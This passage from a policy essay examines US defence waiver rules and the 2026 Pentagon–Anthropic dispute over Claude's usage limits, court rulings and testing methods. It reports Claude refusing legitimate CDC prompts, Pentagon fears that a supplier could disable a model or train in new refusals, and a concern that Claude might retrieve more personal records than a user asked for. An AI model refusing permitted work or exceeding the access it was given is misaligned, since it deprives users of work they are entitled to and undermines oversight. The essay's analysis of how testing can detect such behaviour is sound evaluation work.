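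By contrast, Hegseth's guidance on weapons that stop drones reportedly allows interim or time-bound approval when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the current version, dated 5 November. The corrections listed in that version concern a deputy general counsel's role in legal reviews, so the approval terms are presumably unchanged. The guidance covers these weapons whether or not they use AI.

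| Exception | What officials can set aside | Evidence they need | Time limit | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier Removal Board | Any requirement not in statute | None specified | None specified | Not specified |
| NSPM-11 exception for suppliers | The duty to end a company's contract | Necessity for national security, with steps to reduce the risk | One year | Two White House advisers, within 30 days |
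| DHS waiver | Any requirement of the directive, including prohibited uses | Documented technical and operational reasons | None | No duty to notify Congress or the public |
| Counter-drone interim approval | Waiting for full approval | Tests that support a low or manageable risk | Interim or time-bound | Delays and denials go to a joint task force |

The counter-drone design comes closest to tying an exception to a finding. But "manageable" is vague, and if operators are expected to manage the risk, someone has to test whether they can. NSPM-11 is best on accountability, because the head of an agency must report each exception in writing and can't delegate the job. A good waiver rule would combine the counter-drone design's use of evidence with NSPM-11's reporting requirement.

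Under the counter-drone guidance, officials are also to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This documents the risks of waiting, which ordinary test reports rarely do. It could also distort decisions if nobody records the risks of acting. For example, a base might postpone using a jammer for two weeks because tests show it sometimes cuts off ambulance radios at a nearby hospital. If the report to the task force mentions the delay but not the ambulances, the officials who made a careful decision will appear to have left the base undefended.

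### Anthropic's two restrictions

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is unusually well documented because both sides had to explain their positions in court. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

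On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused a final demand to give up a limit on what its model could be used for, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Claude.

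### Claims that tests could inform

Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). His main reason for the weapons restriction was reliability. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

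Evaluators could test that claim if it were more specific. A gun that defends a ship against missiles and a drone that hunts for people in a city are both autonomous weapons, but an error rate that is acceptable for one could be disastrous for the other. Amodei told the Pentagon by email that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. His public statement gives no error rates and no expiry date for the judgement, which needs one because he was describing the models of February 2026.

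The Pentagon has not published results that show the opposite. According to the court, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. Amodei said the department hadn't accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. Such research would have made sense because Anthropic knows how its models behave in its own tests but can't see how the military uses them, and the Pentagon could have contributed its knowledge of its missions.

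The Pentagon also made a testable claim. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it, and the government didn't rebut this. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

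Their remaining worry was that Anthropic might train new restrictions into a later version. The military can't avoid updates by using an old model for ever. Tests can help detect such changes too. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that the Pentagon and cloud providers already evaluate each new version before approving it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its responses with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. In its record, the Pentagon didn't discuss them or explain why they would fail to catch a change.

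Suppose, as an invented example, that testers give a new version 1,000 typical mission prompts and it refuses none of them. If the prompts are independent, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar prompts. Such a test should catch a broad new restriction, but it wouldn't rule out a refusal that occurs only in a rare situation nobody thought to include, which might be the start of a war. The Pentagon's concern was therefore real, and testing could reduce it but not remove it.

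But the same concern applies to every supplier. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The 30-day target for new models makes the concern more pressing, because the military must put more trust in whoever trained a model when testers have less time with each version.

The most concrete evidence of a refusal is that Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a public health agency, in 2025. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, counted this incident in the Pentagon's favour. The incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, while the military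 used Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions. Testers could have run similar prompts through Claude Gov to see whether it declined them too.

The Pentagon also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the conversation raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. Testing the model could show whether the software would have stopped, but it couldn't settle what the executive meant.

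### Claims about values and authority

Amodei's case against mass domestic surveillance is mainly about values. He argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democracy, and that some of it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. In his view a more accurate model would make this worse, so his objection can't be resolved by showing that a model is accurate.

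Anthropic also raised a practical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Evaluators could test this by giving Claude narrow requests in a simulated database and counting the extra records it retrieves. If it retrieved none, this concern would be smaller, but the result would not address the democratic concern.

The Pentagon's main argument is about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over them. Elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a company's executives, answer for how the country fights. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander planning an operation does need to know in advance what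 her software may be used for.

Anthropic replied that the military had the right to make military decisions and to choose another supplier, and offered to help with the transition. It also claimed the right to decide what it would sell. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that it had gone much further by punishing Anthropic for the company's public criticism.

A test showing that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons would support the restriction, but it wouldn't prove that Anthropic should impose it. Congress could forbid the use, or the Pentagon could adopt the limit itself. A passing result wouldn't oblige Anthropic to sell Claude for that purpose either.

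The dispute may still affect what evaluators learn. A supplier that admits its product isn't ready for some task gives the customer useful safety information. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If so, other suppliers may not disclose their doubts about a product, and government testers would have to find the weaknesses themselves.

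### The position in December 2026

Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the first designation was unlawful and arbitrary and violated the company's constitutional rights. The court noted that the Pentagon had raised no supply chain concern in years of working with Anthropic, and that Michael emailed the company a day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

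On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion and no link to Anthropic's advocacy. It ruled that Hegseth had acted reasonably and within his powers, which didn't require it to decide whether Claude would actually fail in an operation.

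The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude". This is understandable administratively, since contractors had built Claude into many products. But it is close to the opposite of how evaluators recommend setting limits, because it treats a contractor's use of Claude to check paperwork the same as its use in planning a strike.

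On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

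Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

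Michael confirmed on 20 November that the department still considers Anthropic a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That description is broader than the two restrictions in the court record. Asked whether the Pentagon currently uses Claude, he said it doesn't use it for "war activities" or supply chain work, which does not exclude other uses. Units that have replaced Claude with another model need to run new trials with their analysts.

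### When a finding changed a limit

The CDC incident is the clearest case here of an observed problem leading to a change. After the model's refusals, Anthropic loosened a limit by working with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work. A few months later the Pentagon cited the same refusals as a reason to exclude the company altogether. The refusals were much better evidence for the first change than for the second, because the people who fixed the problem were dealing with the model and users involved in the refusals.

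Evaluators hope that when a tool does badly in a trial, an official will narrow its use. None of the other changes shows this happening. It may happen fairly often in secret, but without public examples, outsiders can't easily tell whether tests ever lead officials to restrict a system or only to approve one.

Congress could make this easier to judge by requiring agencies to report every waiver and every new restriction to the relevant committees, in secret where necessary, and to attach the test results behind it. The committees could then see when an official had waived a requirement without test results. This rule would be more direct than the reporting requirements in the bipartisan Senate bill on large AI contractors, because reports from suppliers reveal little about officials' own decisions.
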